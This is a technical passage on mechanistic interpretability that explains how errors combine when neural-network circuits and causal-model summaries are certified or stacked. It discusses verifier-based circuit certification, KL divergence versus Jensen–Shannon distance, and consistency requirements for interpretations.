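All of this concerns a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers, so they suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. Such a guarantee could assume, for instance, that errors point in unrelated directions. The resulting estimate would often be realistic, but it would no longer rule out the possibility that the errors happen to align.

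### Certifying a whole circuit

An analyst can also avoid adding up errors by comparing a circuit with the full network in one step. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for small image classifiers. They choose a test image and require the circuit $C$ to stay close to the full network $G$ on every input $z$ within a given distance of that image:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta.$$

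To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and fix the parts outside the circuit at constant values. They then run a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the two outputs can't differ by more than δ anywhere in the region, the circuit is certified for all of the infinitely many images in it. To find a circuit, they start from the full network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier certifies the result.

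They also ran the same search with sampled inputs in place of the verifier. Across four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits stayed within δ throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, which follows from how the search works. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 12.6 for the circuits found by sampling. The search took about ten minutes per circuit with the verifier and a third of a second with sampling.

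Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the parts that each circuit leaves out. These parts may take any values they would take on some input in a chosen region, so the result doesn't depend on fixing them at a constant such as zero or an average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages passed this stricter test.

Removing parts one at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit. Suppose three parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone changes the output for some inputs, but removing both never does. A search that tries only single removals would therefore keep all three parts, although the part that computes $x_2$ is enough.

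Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This holds when both conditions are certified together, the region for the omitted parts covers the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as possible. The last assumption is strong, because activations from two different inputs often can't occur together in one run.

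The certificates cover the neighbourhoods of particular images, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. The certificates also compare only outputs, and a circuit shows which parts of the network matter but not what those parts compute. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the method for finding circuits gives stable results when the dataset changes. This makes a circuit less likely to be an accident of the chosen examples, but it doesn't limit how far the circuit's output can be from the network's.

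### When a summary is summarised again

Errors can grow in a stack of explanations even if nobody runs any steps in sequence. Rischel and Weichwald, in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show this with a model of a room with two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and with equal probability, and the temperature $T$ is also a whole number from 1 to 100. The probability that $T = n$ is proportional to

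- $1/n^2$ if both air conditioners are set to 100,
- $1/n^3$ if only the first is set to 100,
- $1/100^n$ if the first has any other setting.

The first summary leaves out the effect of the second air conditioner, averaging over its settings. The second summary leaves out the effect of the first air conditioner as well. Now set both to 100 and compare the predictions:

| Model | Probability that T = 1 | Probability that T is above 1 |
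|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| First summary | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Second summary | 98.8% | 1.2% |

(The paper gives 0.01% for the last figure, but its formulas lead to about 1.2%.)

The KL divergence is 0.22 between the original and the first summary, and 0.39 between the first and second summaries. The divergence between the original and the second summary is 1.52, so the sum of the first two divergences, 0.61, is not an upper bound on it.

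To see why, write $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ for the three sets of probabilities, in the order of the table. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p'') = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') + \sum_n p_n \log \frac{p'_n}{p''_n}.$$

The last term compares the two summaries, weighting each temperature by its probability in the original model, and comes to 1.30. The divergence between the two summaries uses the same logarithms but weights them by the first summary's probabilities, which gives only 0.39. The second summary is worst at high temperatures, which the first summary already makes too rare, so the divergence gives the error there little weight. Component tests have a similar weakness because they use only the model's own states.

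### A measure of error that adds up

Rischel and Weichwald replace the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions and draws a temperature from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the temperature reveals about the coin flip, and the distance is its square root. With $m = (p+q)/2$ as the average of the two distributions,

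$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}.$$

The distance is bounded, unlike the KL divergence, because neither distribution can give an outcome more than twice the probability that $m$ gives it. The distance also obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, the separate errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

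The triangle inequality isn't enough for a stack of causal models, because the analyst also has to translate between levels. To test a summary, the analyst chooses an intervention on its variables, translates it into an intervention on the original model, runs that model and translates the result back. The translation can be ambiguous. For example, a summary might have one variable for total cholesterol where the original has separate variables for two types with different effects on health. Rischel and Weichwald require the analyst to assign a probability to each way of carrying out the intervention, so any resulting mismatch counts towards the error.

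The proof therefore needs a second property, that processing two distributions the same way can't increase the distance between them. If a temperature reveals little about the coin flip, nothing computed from that temperature can reveal more. In terms of the earlier recursion, every shared step has a stretching factor of at most 1. The error of a summary is defined as the largest distance over all interventions on its variables, so the result doesn't depend on which interventions the analyst sampled. Together, these properties guarantee that the error of two stacked summaries is at most the sum of their errors.

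The same property gives a bound for steps in sequence, but the bound is of little use for an ordinary neural network. The network's steps are deterministic, so any two different outputs are perfectly distinguishable. If a step's error is the largest distance over all inputs, a step that is wrong on one input in a million has the same error as a step that is always wrong.

For comparing next-token probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon distance is more useful than the KL divergence researchers usually report, because only the former guarantees that the errors from successive simplifications add up to a bound on the total. For example, an analyst who replaces a language model's MLPs with transcoders and then prunes the resulting graph could measure the distance between the outputs before and after each step, using the same inputs. The average distance between the original model and the pruned graph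 can't exceed the sum of the two averages.

### Averaging over interventions

Nobody can check every intervention on a large network, so Méloux and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of validity measures, propose a causal abstraction error that averages over sampled interventions. Each sample compares the explanation's prediction with the system's result, translated into the explanation's terms. Some samples also disturb variables that the explanation leaves out. About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the invalid explanations in their benchmark. Detecting rarer faults takes more interventions. A sample of 30 would miss a fault that affects one intervention in a thousand about 97% of the time.

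Méloux and colleagues state that valid explanations remain valid under this measure when an analyst stacks them. That covers errors of zero. For small errors, a linear bound follows from the triangle inequality under some further assumptions. For a given intervention, let $u$ be the network's result translated into the terms of the first summary, $v$ the first summary's own prediction, and $w$ the second summary's prediction. Let $t$ be the map from the first summary's terms to the second's. Then

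$$D(w, t(u)) \le D(w, t(v)) + D(t(v), t(u)) \le e_2 + L\,e_1,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two summaries and $L$ is the most that $t$ can stretch a difference. If $t$ never stretches differences, $L$ is at most 1 and the total is at most $e_1 + e_2$.

The bound also holds for averages, as long as the analyst tests both summaries on matching interventions. If the second summary is tested on a different mix of interventions, its average error may not reflect its error on the ones that matter for the stack. The measure of difference must also obey the triangle inequality. Squared error, one of the options that Méloux and colleagues mention, does not. Two errors of 1 in the same direction add up to an error of 2, whose square is 4, but their squares add up to only 2. Taking square roots before averaging fixes this.

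### When structure and behaviour must agree

Gauderis and colleagues use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, to define how an interpretation should relate to a network. They represent the network's structure as a diagram of boxes connected by wires. One map, written $\cdot$, assigns to each box $f$ the function that it computes. The analyst can then explain a box in two ways. The map $I_S$ goes directly from the box to an explanation in human terms, while $I_C$ starts from the function. Gauderis and colleagues require that both give the same result:

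$$I_S(f) = I_C([[f]]).$$

Mathematicians say such a diagram of maps commutes. In the 2-SAT network, an analyst who labels the first block "parser" must reach the same label by studying the function the block computes. This rules out labels based only on a box's position, because two boxes that compute the same function must get the same explanation. The maps must also preserve the wiring, so the explanation of several connected boxes is the combination of their separate explanations.

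This is a consistency requirement, and an uninformative interpretation can meet it by describing every box as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require the explanation to reconstruct each box's function to within a tolerance ε.

Among the interpretations that meet these requirements, they prefer the one with the shortest description. In one example, a network classifies pictures by animal and colour, and both outputs use a shared intermediate result. Removing an unnecessary connection between this result and the colour output shortens the description from 1,824 bits to 1,744. Their main theorem concerns this kind of reduction and limits the length of the explanation, but not its error.

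Their framework has one tolerance for each part and another for the whole network, but they prove no theorem connecting the two, and so no bound on the whole network's error when its parts match only approximately. They place transcoders among the methods that must match each component, and attribution graphs among those that must match only the network's overall behaviour.

Rischel and Weichwald rely on two properties that would connect the errors of the parts to the error of the whole. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, and no component can increase it. If both hold, replacing one box with its reconstruction changes the whole by at most $\varepsilon$, so replacing all $n$ boxes one after another changes it by at most $n\varepsilon$.

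Gauderis and colleagues suggest Euclidean distance or KL divergence as possible measures, but neither has both properties in general. KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, and Euclidean distance grows whenever a component stretches differences between vectors. An analyst using Euclidean distance therefore still needs the stretching factor of every step.
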